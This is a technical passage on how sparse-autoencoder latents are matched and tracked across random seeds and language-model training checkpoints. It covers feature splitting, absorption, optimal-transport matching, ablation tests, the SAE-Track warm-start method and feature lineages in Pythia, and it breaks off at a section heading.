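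The dictionary method found few stable latents in the random GPT-2, so the method alone can't explain stability, which depends on something the network learned. But stability can still reflect a bias, shared by all the runs, towards dividing up what was learned in a particular way. For example, every seed might find "blue square" because every seed has the same sparsity penalty. Agreement across dictionaries of different sizes, types and training data is better evidence than agreement across seeds, because those runs have fewer biases in common.

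A method can detect changes in a network even if its latents are not the network's real units. If it divides activations the same way every time, a difference between two checkpoints that clearly exceeds the noise floor must come from the network. The meaning of that difference is less certain. Suppose blue and square vary independently at one checkpoint and rise and fall together at the next. Every seed might then replace the two separate latents with one for "blue square", and the change would pass any test against the noise floor. The dictionaries would show a new feature even though the network had changed how it uses two old ones.

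## Matches that allow splits, and matches tested by ablation

Suppose an old dictionary has separate latents for "blue" and "square", and a new one has a single latent for "blue square". The Hungarian method would pair "blue square" with one of the two old latents and pair the other with an unrelated latent. The other old latent would then seem to have vanished, even though it matches "blue square" equally well.

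### One feature, several latents

In the reverse case, called feature splitting, several latents replace one. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a format for writing computer files as text. A larger dictionary replaced it with three latents, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting can make latents clearer. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for the word "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a yes-or-no property of a prompt that was split among at least ten latents, each of which fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme.

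The best-known splits appear when researchers enlarge a dictionary, but the dictionary's sparsity and type also affect splitting. Paulo and Belrose cite a benchmark in which JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries split features more often than ReLU dictionaries.

To compare dictionaries of different sizes, Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose directions had a cosine above a threshold, then swapped each connected group as a unit. Some latents in the larger dictionary were linked to several in the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would be to "blue" and "square". The result is like the event graph used in cluster tracking, but with links based on cosines instead of shared members. The links depend on the threshold, and they don't measure how much of a latent went to each latent it is linked to.

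### Latents with holes

Absorption is harder to notice. A latent seems to represent a general feature but doesn't fire on some examples of it, because a more specific latent fires there and also supplies the general direction. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports an example in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. One latent fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead.

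The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it adds roughly as much of that direction. Removing it lowered the network's score for the correct first letter far more than removing any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues deleted its "starts with S" component, removing the rest of it had little effect.

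The sparsity penalty encourages this. When two perpendicular features both have strength 1, a single latent along the diagonal can represent both with a firing strength of $\sqrt2$, while two separate latents would have a total firing strength of 2.

Better training would not prevent absorption. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that under the standard objective, an optimal dictionary cannot contain two latents with different directions if one fires only when the other does. "Labrador" and "dog" are such a pair. Splitting "dog" into breeds removes the pair, and so does absorption, which leaves "dog" to fire only on dogs that have no latent of their own. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting. The argument concerns idealised dictionaries whose firing strengths can take any values, including ones an encoder could not compute. It does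 not conflict with Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, because that theorem assumes that every combination of atoms occurs, and "Labrador" never occurs without "dog".

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. They think their measure underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where a single absorbing latent dominates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* objects that the measure depends on three hand-set thresholds and has no estimate of false positives. Either way, a researcher who uses a wider or sparser dictionary at a later checkpoint may find that the "starts with S" latent no longer fires on some words, even if the network still represents their first letters.

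### Moving one dictionary's weight onto another's

Suvorikova and colleagues replace the list of pairs with a table that shows how much of each latent corresponds to each latent in the other dictionary. They first give every latent a weight, its share of the dictionary's total energy:

$$a_j=\frac{\sum_x h_j(x)^2}{\sum_\ell\sum_x h_\ell(x)^2}.$$

Since every decoder direction has length one, $h_j(x)^2$ is the squared length of the vector latent $j$ adds on token $x$. A latent that fires rarely or weakly therefore gets a small weight. We write $b_k$ for the weights in the second dictionary.

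The table $P$, called a transport plan, moves the first set of weights onto the second. Entry $P_{jk}$ is the weight that goes from $j$ to $k$, so each row must add up to $a_j$ and each column to $b_k$. Moving weight between latents costs more if they fire on different tokens. Using the co-activation $\rho_{act}$, Suvorikova and colleagues set the cost per unit at $c_{jk}=2-2\rho_{act}(j,k)$ and choose the plan that minimises

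$$\sum_{j,k}P_{jk}\,c_{jk}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,a\otimes b).$$

The second term favours plans that spread each latent's weight over all the latents in the other dictionary in proportion to their size. It makes the solution unique and quick to compute, but a large $\varepsilon$ blurs the matches. The fraction of latent $j$ that goes to latent $k$ is $P_{jk}/a_j$. The total cost measures how much the two dictionaries differ, and each latent's part of it shows where.

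An earlier method, *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), also lets one unit correspond to several, but gives every unit the same weight. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) represent each latent by the activations on which it fires most strongly. They use optimal transport to measure how far one latent's set of activations would have to move to become another's, then match each latent to its nearest counterpart in another layer. Several latents can share a counterpart, but each latent has only one, so this method does not show how a latent divides.

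### The square-root rule

Suppose several new latents divide an old latent's tokens among themselves. Each fires with the old strength on its own tokens, is silent elsewhere, and adds the old direction. If part $k$ has a share $p$ of the old latent's energy, then $\sum_x h_j h_k=\sum_x h_k^2=p\sum_x h_j^2$, and

$$\rho_{act}(j,k)=\frac{p\sum_x h_j^2}{\sqrt{\sum_x h_j^2}\,\sqrt{p\sum_x h_j^2}}=\sqrt p.$$

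The parts of a 60/40 split therefore score 0.77 and 0.63. Three equal parts score 0.58 each, and ten equal parts score 0.32 each. With a threshold of 0.7, a part needs at least 49% of the energy to count as a match. The 60/40 split would count as one survivor and one birth, and the three-way split as one death and three births, although the new latents together add exactly what the old one did. If the comparison includes only the old latent and its parts, the transport plan must divide the old latent 60/40 between the two parts, or equally among the three.

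The rule can also help check whether a latent reported as missing has in fact split. In a clean split, the squares of the scores add up to 1, so three scores of 0.58 on separate sets of tokens account for all of the old latent. If the latent had vanished, the squares would add up to much less.

Thresholds from cluster tracking do not carry over directly. If a latent always fires with the same strength, its energy is proportional to the number of tokens on which it fires. The Jaccard overlap between the latent and one of its parts is then $p$, and their co-activation is $\sqrt p$, so a co-activation threshold of 0.7 is equivalent to a Jaccard threshold of 0.49.

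Features can also split more than once. If 60% of a latent goes to X and half of X later goes to Y, multiplying the fractions gives Y 30% of the original. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, for clean successive splits, this product approaches the fraction found by comparing Y directly with the original as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In a real chain of checkpoints, a large gap between the product and the direct fraction would suggest drift or a wrong link.

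### An absorbed latent in the transport plan

Suppose a general latent fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens, and a specific one fires with strength 1 on 20 of them. In a second dictionary, the general latent fires only on the other 80 tokens. A combined latent fires on the 20 with strength $\sqrt2$, so its energy is 40. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the cheapest plan in this situation, with no $\varepsilon$ term, is:

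| Energy moved | To the general latent (80) | To the combined latent (40) |
|---|---|---|
| From the general latent (100) | 80 | 20 |
| From the specific latent (20) | 0 | 20 |

The 20% of the general latent that goes to the combined latent equals the absorbed share. One-to-one matching would miss the change because it would pair the two general latents at a co-activation of $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 0.89, and the specific latent with the combined one at 1.00, so both would seem to survive. But the combined latent points 45 degrees away from the old specific one, and removing the combined latent would also remove the general feature.

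The result depends on setting the costs from firing patterns. Suvorikova and colleagues give a counterexample with causal costs, in which the two features push the output in opposite directions and the lowest-cost plan no longer shows the absorbed share.

### Weight that has to go somewhere

The plan must move all the weight, so it assigns a latent's weight to other latents even when that latent has no real successor. Changes in strength can also look like merges. Suppose two latents never fire together and each has half the energy. At the next checkpoint, both fire on the same tokens as before, but the first has 75% of the energy and the second has 25%. To match these new shares, the plan must move half of the second latent's weight to the first.

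The problem is visible in the cost, because weight moved between latents that never fire together has the maximum cost of 2. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore define a second fraction, which counts only the weight moved at or below a chosen cost. Requiring a co-activation of at least 0.7 limits the cost to 0.6, but this brings back a threshold that some parts of a split will fail. Another option is unbalanced transport, which lets weight stay unmatched but adds a penalty for it. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that small errors in the costs change unbalanced plans only slightly, but their main experiments use the balanced version.

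### Tests on four language models

Suvorikova and colleagues first trained five dictionaries of 64 latents, each with a different seed, on TinyStories-1M, a very small model trained on children's stories. They compared the dictionaries on stories about animals and about families. A latent from one seed and a latent from another both fired most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On the family stories, the plan sent 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. The first latent therefore resembles part of the second, which a single similarity score cannot show.

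The dictionaries differed slightly more on family stories (average cost 1.054) than on animal stories (1.028). Both comparisons used the same dictionaries, so the gap came from the text alone. About 64% of it came from changes in the latents' weights and 36% from changes in which latents fired together. The gap remained with 20 seeds but did not replicate in larger models, where the confidence intervals all included zero with ten seeds each on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M.

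A more consistent pattern was that weak latents accounted for a larger share of the cost than of the energy. In dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 latents for the three larger models, the strongest latents, which held half the energy, accounted for 16% to 29% of the cost, while the weakest, which held a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40%. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents fire rarely and contribute little to reconstruction.

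Suvorikova and colleagues caution that the fractions depend on the texts, the similarity measure and $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.60, correcting for the cost of comparing each dictionary with itself removed about three quarters of the gap between topics. Their confidence intervals cover the choice of texts but not the choice of seed, which added about twice as much uncertainty as the texts did when they used five seeds. The intervals can also be too narrow when a few rare documents have a large influence. Because the plan is based only on firing patterns, a large fraction does not show that two latents have the same effect on the network.

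### Removing a latent and its match

Karl Li's *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (November 2026) directly tests the effects of ablating features in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. These networks cut an image into patches and compute a vector for each patch, which plays the role of a token's activations in a language model.

Li trained five dictionaries with different seeds in each of three settings and sampled 128 latents from each dictionary. The Hungarian method, applied to decoder directions, gave each latent a match in each of the other four dictionaries, for 2,560 pairs per setting. Li then removed the latent and its match separately, ran the later layers each time, and compared the changes $e_j$ and $e_k$ in the encoder's output over 500 held-out images:

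$$\text{output error}=\frac{\sum\|e_k-e_j\|^2}{\sum\|e_j\|^2}.$$

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first. A second effect in the same direction as the first but only half as large just passes. The test is demanding because a pair can pass only if the causal similarity of the two effects is at least 0.87, whatever their sizes.

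| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in each dictionary | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Latents active per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that pass | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Passes using up to eight latents | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| Passes using a weighted sum of all latents | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |

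On 500 new images, the number of passing pairs changed by at most 12 in any setting. The choice of a 0.25 bound affects how many pairs pass, but not the order of the settings. At DINOv2 layer 6, 7.5% of pairs pass with a bound of 0.1 and 16.3% with a bound of 0.5.

Pairs in the controls almost never passed. Li matched latents to those in dictionaries whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. One of 5,120 pairs passed when the dictionaries were trained on random activations with the same covariance as the real ones.

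The settings differ in several ways, so the experiment cannot show why layer 6 did so badly. The layer 6 dictionaries had many more active latents per token, and an edit at that layer passes through more later layers.

Every pair that passed had a cosine above 0.7 for both the decoder directions and the encoder weights, but at layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs that met this condition failed. The test is also harder when an edit must carry over to several dictionaries. Of the 640 latents sampled in each setting, 50, 211 and 368 passed with their matches in all four other dictionaries.

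Splitting could explain the failures if several latents in the second dictionary together made the contribution of one in the first. Li tested this by replacing the single match with up to eight latents, chosen to reproduce the original contribution as closely as possible. This added at most five passes in any setting, while a weighted sum of all the second dictionary's latents added 41 to 62. Clean splits were therefore rare between these dictionaries, which were the same size and differed only in seed.

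The replacements do not rule out a change of axes. In the earlier map example, the best weighted sum of the four diagonal latents reproduces the north latent's contribution with an error of about 0.43, which would exceed a bound of 0.25.

### Predicting the result more cheaply

Running the later layers for every removal is slow, so Li tested two shortcuts. One, the cosine rule, predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96, much stricter than the usual 0.7, and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. Li fitted both thresholds in a separate setting. The rule was wrong for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs, mostly because it rejected pairs that passed.

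The layer rule compares what the two latents add at the layer itself. The squared distance between the contributions $h_jd_j$ and $h_kd_k$, divided by the squared size of the first, is

$$\text{layer error}=1+r^2-2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the co-activation, and $r$ the second latent's overall firing strength divided by the first's. Suppose $c=0.95$, $\rho=0.90$ and $r=0.90$. The layer error is 1 + 0.81 − 1.539, or about 0.27, so the rule predicts a failure. Each value looks good alone, but the shortfalls add up.

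When a feature splits, a part with a share $p$ of the energy has $c=1$ and $r=\rho=\sqrt p$, so the formula gives it a layer error of $1-p$. The part needs at least 75% of the energy to pass, so both parts of a 60/40 split fail.

With a bound of 0.25, the layer rule was wrong for only 23 to 34 pairs per setting. Li added the rule after seeing the main results, and that timing could have favoured it, but it also beat the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of latents. At DINOv2 layer 6, the layer rule took 0.010 seconds per pair, compared with 1.081 seconds for the output test.

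One of its errors persisted on a third set of images. That pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, so the later layers magnified a small difference. When an edit's final effect matters, Li recommends screening pairs with the layer rule and then running the output test.

### When the network changes too

Both studies compare dictionaries trained on one unchanged network, so the two dictionaries receive identical activations, and the effect of removing a feature passes through the same later layers. Between two checkpoints, both the activations and the later layers differ.

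The transport plan needs the fewest changes, because co-activations and energies do not depend on the axes of activation space. But training can strengthen some features more than others, which shifts the energy shares and forces weight to move between unrelated latents.

The layer rule is justified within one network because identical contributions at a layer must have identical effects on the output. This justification fails across two checkpoints, because different later layers can turn the same contribution into different effects, or different contributions into the same effect. The decoder cosine $c$ also requires the two checkpoints' axes to agree.

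The output test still works for language models with the same vocabulary, as long as each feature's removal is run through the later layers of its own checkpoint. Vision encoders like these need an extra step, because their output is a set of vectors whose axes may have changed. The test also penalizes differences in the size of the effect. If removing a feature has the same kind of effect at a later checkpoint but 1.6 times as strongly, the error is 0.6², or 0.36, and the pair fails even though its causal similarity is 1. Reporting the size ratio and the similarity separately would distinguish a feature that grew stronger from one that changed its role.

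This test can also have a very high noise floor. At DINOv2 layer 6, 88% of pairs failed even though the network had not changed.

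## Warm start through pretraining: SAE-Track

A warm start avoids the matching problem by training only the first dictionary from scratch. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to pretraining with a method called SAE-Track. The method trains a dictionary on the first checkpoint, copies its weights into the dictionary for the second checkpoint, and briefly trains that dictionary on the second checkpoint's activations. It repeats the copying and brief training for each later checkpoint. Latent 40,671 in each later dictionary therefore starts as a copy of latent 40,671 in the one before, so a researcher can follow it by its number.

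Xu and colleagues give three reasons for working this way. Separate dictionaries learn different latents even when trained on the same network, those latents are hard to align, and training a new dictionary from scratch for each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints would take a lot of compute.

### Models, schedule and token budgets

The SAE-Track experiments used three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and Stanford's reproductions of GPT-2 small and medium. The main results come from standard ReLU dictionaries trained on the activations entering layer 4 of Pythia-410M.

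Pythia's developers saved checkpoints at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. SAE-Track uses all of them up to step 23,000 and then one every 5,000 steps, on the grounds that features change more slowly late in training.

The first dictionary trains on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each. The 58 dictionaries in the Pythia-410M chain use about 1.1 billion tokens in total. Training every dictionary on 300 million would take about 17 billion.

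The last dictionary in the chain was similar in loss, explained variance and number of active latents to one that Xu and colleagues trained from scratch on the final checkpoint, so the warm start seems to reduce quality very little. But similar averages are not evidence that the two dictionaries contain the same latents. The short updates also make persistence harder to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues found that reconstruction improves long before latents settle, so after 15 million tokens a latent may be close to its old position partly because it has not had time to move.

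### The continuity theorem

The justification for a warm start is that activations change only slightly from one training step to the next. Let $x^{(t)}$ be the network's activation on a fixed token after step $t$. Suppose that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights below this layer never has a length above $G$, and that changing those weights by a distance $\delta$ moves the activation by at most $L\delta$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by at most $\eta G$, so

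$$\|x^{(t)}-x^{(t-1)}\|\le \eta L G.$$

For any small $\epsilon$, a learning rate below $\epsilon/(LG)$ keeps the change below $\epsilon$.

This covers a single step, and neighbouring dictionaries in the chain are usually much further apart. Over $n$ steps the individual changes can add up, which gives

$$\|x^{(t+n)}-x^{(t)}\|\le n\,\eta L G.$$

The bound is a thousand times larger across a gap of 1,000 steps than for a single step, and five thousand times larger across the later gaps. If one step can move an activation by at most 0.1, for example, the bound after 1,000 steps is 100. *Features have life history. And we should care* reports that activations at layer 5 of Pythia-160M had an average length of about 40 at step 10,000. A vector of that length can reverse direction completely by moving 80, so a bound of 100 doesn't rule out any change of direction.

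Training steps partly cancel each other, so activations probably move much less than the bound allows, but we would have to measure them to know how much less. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, but Pythia's developers used Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real training may not meet their assumptions and present the theorem as motivation for the method.

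Even a tight bound would apply only to the network's activations. A latent's role can still change while the activations barely move, if a different assignment of roles among the latents gives a slightly lower loss.

### Maintaining, grouping and shifting

Xu and colleagues distinguish token-level latents, which fire mostly on one word such as "century", from concept-level latents, which fire on a set of related words. For example, one concept-level latent might fire on both "authentication" and "getRole()". They set aside latents that never or hardly ever fire, sampled 256 of the others at random, and read the passages on which each one fired most strongly at successive checkpoints. They sorted the histories into three patterns:

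- **Maintaining:** a token-level latent keeps firing on the same word.
- **Grouping:** a latent that fired on an apparently random mixture comes to fire on one word or concept.
- **Shifting:** a token-level latent moves to a different word or to a concept.

An earlier version of the paper gives these examples from Pythia-410M:

| Latent | Step 0 | Steps 5,000–11,000 | Step 143,000 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
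| 61,632 | "information" | "information" | "information" | Maintaining |
| 36,072 | "infrastructures", "Kim" | "compelling", "uneasy", "KM" | "compelling", "credible" | Grouping |
| 30,867 | "Cataldo", "Catalonia", "Catalyst" | "Catalan", "Louisa", "Louis" | "Luis", "Miguel", "Fernando" | Shifting to a concept |
| 40,671 | "ignorance" | "Function", "graisse" | "Function" | Shifting to a word |

Token-level latents exist at step 0, before training, while concept-level latents appear later. Xu and colleagues explain that token-level latents exist this early because a network with random weights still produces similar activations for the same word in similar contexts.

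To measure how concepts form, they take the 25 token positions on which a latent fires most strongly at the final checkpoint. At each earlier checkpoint, they compute the average cosine similarity between the network's activations on those positions, and subtract the average for randomly chosen positions:

$$M_i(t)=\overline{\mathrm{Sim}}\big(A_i^{t}\big)-\overline{\mathrm{Sim}}\big(A_{\text{random}}^{t}\big).$$

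This progress measure was typically high from the start for token-level latents, but began lower and rose gradually for concept-level latents. The inherited numbering cannot have produced this result, because the measure uses only the final dictionary and the network's own activations. A second version, which compares firing strengths instead of activations, does use the intermediate dictionaries. However, choosing the positions at the final checkpoint biases the measure towards a rise, because a group of tokens that had similar activations early in training and drifted apart later would never enter the sample.

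The measure also fails when all activations point in nearly the same direction, as they did early in the training of Stanford's GPT-2 small. If random positions have an average similarity of 0.99, the measure cannot exceed 0.01. Xu and colleagues call this feature collapse. They found that tracking became unstable around the collapse, and they advise studying only later checkpoints.

### Same number, different meaning

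Latent 40,671 kept its number throughout training, but its strongest examples changed from "ignorance" to "Function". If those examples are typical, the first and last versions fire on almost none of the same tokens, so their co-activation would be close to 0 and their descriptions would not agree. By both criteria, the two versions would be different features, and a label written at step 0 would be false by step 11,000.

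The number also doesn't show what happened to "ignorance". The network may have stopped representing the word in a way that a single latent could capture, or another latent may now fire on it. Finding out requires searching the later dictionary for such a latent, and a warm start was supposed to make this matching unnecessary. If one exists, the feature persisted and only the latent assigned to it changed. Between steps 5,000 and 11,000, latent 40,671 fired on both "Function" and "graisse", the French word for fat. These words have no obvious connection to each other or to "ignorance", so this looks more like a latent being reused than one feature changing gradually.

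Latent 30,867 looks more like an example of the chain problem in topic models. "Catalonia" resembles "Catalan", and "Louis" resembles "Luis", but "Catalyst" and "Fernando" have little in common.

A third case is harder to classify. At step 0, latent 20,242 fired on the word "firm" in any sense. Of the six examples Xu and colleagues print, three concern companies and three use the word to mean solid or resolute. Between steps 5,000 and 11,000, four of the six concern companies, and at the end all six do. The label "firm" is still accurate, but it no longer fully describes the latent. If another latent now fires on the other meaning, as may be the case, the original latent split. A split can't be recorded by inherited numbers, because each latent has exactly one successor, as each topic does in Blei and Lafferty's model.

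A shared index number is therefore evidence that the later feature was trained from the earlier one, but showing that the feature persisted requires a further check. The simplest is to run the first and last dictionaries on the same tokens, each with its own checkpoint, and compare the feature's firing patterns.

### Directions that keep moving

Xu and colleagues also compared each latent's decoder direction with its direction at the final checkpoint. Early in training, most of the cosines were low. A typical latent's cosine stayed low for a while, rose quickly and then levelled off.

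In SAE-Track, a latent counts as "formed" once its meaning has settled for good, but its direction often kept turning after that point. Latents in the maintaining group count as formed from step 0, so all of their drift happened while they fired on the same word. If the network moves a feature to a new direction, the latent's encoder and decoder can both follow it without changing which tokens the latent fires on.

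The levelling off is weaker evidence that directions eventually settle. Each cosine must reach 1 at the final checkpoint, where the direction is compared with itself. A direction that turned through 90 degrees at a constant rate would have a cosine of 0.71 with its final position halfway through the turn and 0.95 after 80% of it. Its curve would flatten even though the direction never slowed down. Comparing each direction with the previous one, and allowing for the number of steps between them, would show whether the turning slows.

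The finding that directions drift after meaning settles is more secure, because a warm start works against drift. Each latent begins where its predecessor ended and trains only briefly. *Features have life history. And we should care* also found that firing patterns settle long before directions do, using separately trained dictionaries without warm starts. Some of the movement in SAE-Track could still come from the dictionary's own training. Continuing to train a dictionary on an unchanged checkpoint, 15 million tokens at a time, would measure this movement and provide a noise floor for warm starts.

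Drift matters for studies that apply one fixed dictionary to many checkpoints. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained a dictionary on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to 24 earlier ones. Fewer than 3% of its labelled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, compared with more than 99% at the end. The share fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the network may have been reorganising its features or learning less effectively for a time. If directions in this model drift as they do in the smaller ones, the network may also have learned some concepts earlier, along directions that the final dictionary could not detect.

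### Tracking backwards

The first dictionary in the chain trains on a network with random weights, where the only meaningful latents are token-level ones. Every later dictionary starts from that arrangement and trains on at most a twentieth as many tokens as the first. Old latents might therefore persist because training started from them, leaving too few latents free for the complex features that the network learns later.

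Xu and colleagues tested this by starting from the final dictionary and training it on successively earlier checkpoints. The progress measures and direction curves kept the same overall shape. Xu and colleagues conclude that the convergence comes from the network's features and not from the forward order.

The direction curves and the firing-strength version of the progress measure support this. A chain that began with a mature dictionary reproduced their patterns, which should not have happened if the patterns existed only because the original chain began with a random network. The activation version of the measure adds no evidence, because it doesn't depend on the intermediate dictionaries.

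Reversing the order does not remove the effect of inheritance, however. In both directions, each latent starts from its position at the neighbouring checkpoint and trains briefly, so both chains would exaggerate persistence in the same way. If the backward run starts from the last dictionary of the forward chain, any crowding out has already happened, and training backwards cannot restore features that the dictionary never learned. Starting from a dictionary trained from scratch on the final checkpoint would avoid this second problem.

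The similar curves also describe latents in general, so they do not show that individual latents have matching histories. A stricter test would follow the "Function" latent backwards from the final checkpoint to see whether it returns to "ignorance".

### Chains from different seeds

Both directions also leave open how much of a latent's history depends on the random seed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, most latents did not reappear under another seed. A forward chain also starts from a model with random weights, so another seed would probably give it a largely different set of latents at step 0.

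Running two chains from different seeds would show how much this matters. A researcher could match their latents at the final checkpoint and trace each pair back. Suppose both chains end with a latent for "Function", but it descends from "ignorance" in one and from "Tuesday" in the other. The shift from "ignorance" would then be an artifact of SAE training, although the final latent may capture something real. If most pairs also match at earlier checkpoints, their histories are much more likely to reflect the network. The chains should also see their training text in different orders, since *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a shared order probably makes latents easier to match across seeds. For Pythia-410M, a second chain would take another 1.1 billion tokens.

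Xu and colleagues do not claim that every latent keeps its meaning. In an appendix, they describe strict tracking of the initial features as impractical because activations that were distinct at the start can merge, real checkpoints are too far apart for the theorem to apply, and two dictionaries trained on the same activations can diverge. They call SAE-Track a study tool, intended "not to enforce strict feature-tracking consistency". Their conclusions about when kinds of features form are compatible with that caveat, but a claim that a particular latent represents the same feature at two checkpoints also needs the direct comparison.

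### Other methods since SAE-Track

Several later studies of pretraining have used other methods. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2026) train crosscoders on several checkpoints at once. *Learning to Read Out* also fits one shared dictionary, but to the network's output weights instead of its activations. Researchers have also used warm starts for fine-tuned models, where there may be only one step, from the original network to the fine-tuned one.

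A warm start still has a practical advantage over joint training for studying a network while it trains. Training each new dictionary requires only the latest checkpoint and the previous dictionary, so researchers can add dictionaries during pretraining without changing the earlier ones.

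## Separate dictionaries matched afterwards: feature life histories in Pythia

Researchers can also train every checkpoint's dictionary from scratch and match the latents afterwards. Because no latent starts from an earlier one, a match is better evidence that a feature persisted than a latent number carried over from an earlier dictionary. A missing match is harder to interpret, because the network may have changed or the dictionary may have learned different latents. Stecher and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Features have life history. And we should care* to follow latents through the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

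### From latents to lineages

Stecher and colleagues used seven checkpoints, at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, and four layers of each model. They trained a separate TopK dictionary for every combination, 28 per model, with 32 latents active per token. In Pythia-160M each dictionary had 49,152 latents. They then built lineages in four steps:

1. Run each dictionary on its own checkpoint's activations over the same validation text, and keep the latents that fire on at least 0.5% of it.
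2. Compute the correlation between the firing patterns of every latent at one checkpoint and every latent at the next.
3. Pair the latents one to one, and keep the pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5.
4. Join the pairs from successive checkpoints into chains.

A latent with no match at the previous checkpoint counts as a birth, and one with no match at the next checkpoint counts as a death.

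A few lineages are "persistent carriers", meaning they are stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0 and sit at the top of a hierarchy. Each carrier has at least ten narrower latents below it, which fire mostly on tokens where the carrier also fires. Pythia-160M has 51 carriers (29 at layer 2, 16 at layer 5, six at layer 8 and none at layer 11), and Pythia-410M has 49. One carrier at layer 8, with 243 narrower latents below it, fires on words that open a sentence and frame what follows, such as "Although", "Despite" and "If".

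Stecher and colleagues call the carriers and the latents below them a scaffold, and argue that it is largely set within the first 1% of training. By the end of training, the scaffold includes 64% of the tracked latents in Pythia-160M and 53% in Pythia-410M.

### Births by step 1,000

Of the 51 carriers in Pythia-160M, 37 were present by step 1,000. Stecher and colleagues report that a stricter definition of persistence strengthens this result:

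| Required checkpoints (of six) | Carriers | Born by step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 | 51 | 73% |
| At least 5 | 43 | 86% |
| All 6 | 37 | 100% |

The last row is true by definition, since step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints. The other rows add little, because every row has 37 early carriers (73% of 51 and 86% of 43), and the stricter rules only remove carriers that were born later. The share of carriers with a weak precursor in the untrained network also rises, from 39% to 54%, but their number stays at 20.

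The first row is better evidence, but the rule still favours latents born early. A latent born at step 80,000 can appear at only three of the six checkpoints, so it cannot qualify. A fairer comparison would measure what share of the latents born at each checkpoint survives the next two or three links.

Stecher and colleagues also report that features emerge, die and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Part of this could come from the spacing of the checkpoints. Suppose that every comparison of two dictionaries produces the same number $n$ of false births and deaths, however far apart the checkpoints are. One comparison covers the first 1,000 steps and five cover the remaining 142,000, so the ratio of the two rates is

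$$\frac{n/1{,}000}{5n/142{,}000}=28.4.$$

Dictionary noise alone could therefore make the first interval look 28 times as busy.

The raw counts of births are more convincing because they don't depend on the length of the interval. Stecher and colleagues count one event for each token on which a new latent fires. In Pythia-160M they found about 1.29 million birth events in the first phase of training and 0.25 million in the two later phases combined. Equal noise in every comparison would have put most of the events in the later phases, so the early burst of births is probably real. Deaths don't follow this pattern, with 225,000 events in the first phase and 443,000 afterwards, many of them from a single layer.

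### Which latents the lineages leave out

The 0.5% cutoff is high for these dictionaries. With 32 of 49,152 latents active per token, the average latent fires on 0.065% of tokens, so a latent needs nearly eight times the average rate to enter the study. At the last checkpoint, 2,408 latents in Pythia-160M met the cutoff, about 1.2% of the total across the four layers. The stable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, so many similar latents would fall below the cutoff.

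The cutoff can also create births and deaths. If a latent fires on 0.6% of tokens at one checkpoint and 0.4% at the next, its lineage ends even if it still responds to the same thing. If its rate later recovers, a new lineage begins.

One-to-one matching also records splits as births. If a latent splits cleanly 60/40, the square-root rule gives the two parts scores of 0.77 and 0.63 with the original. (The rule uses co-activation, which is close to correlation for latents that fire this rarely.) Both scores exceed the 0.5 threshold, but the matching allows the original only one successor, so it records the other part as new. When two latents merge, it records one of them as dying. Stecher and colleagues do record which latents contain which others, and some of the narrower latents that join the scaffold could be the missing parts of splits. Containment alone can't show whether they are, because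 a narrow latent can also appear below a broad one without taking any of its tokens.

Like a chain of topics, a lineage can drift. Most links probably have correlations well above the minimum of 0.5, but showing that a carrier at step 143,000 is the same feature as its ancestor at step 1,000 requires comparing the two directly.

### Removing the carriers together

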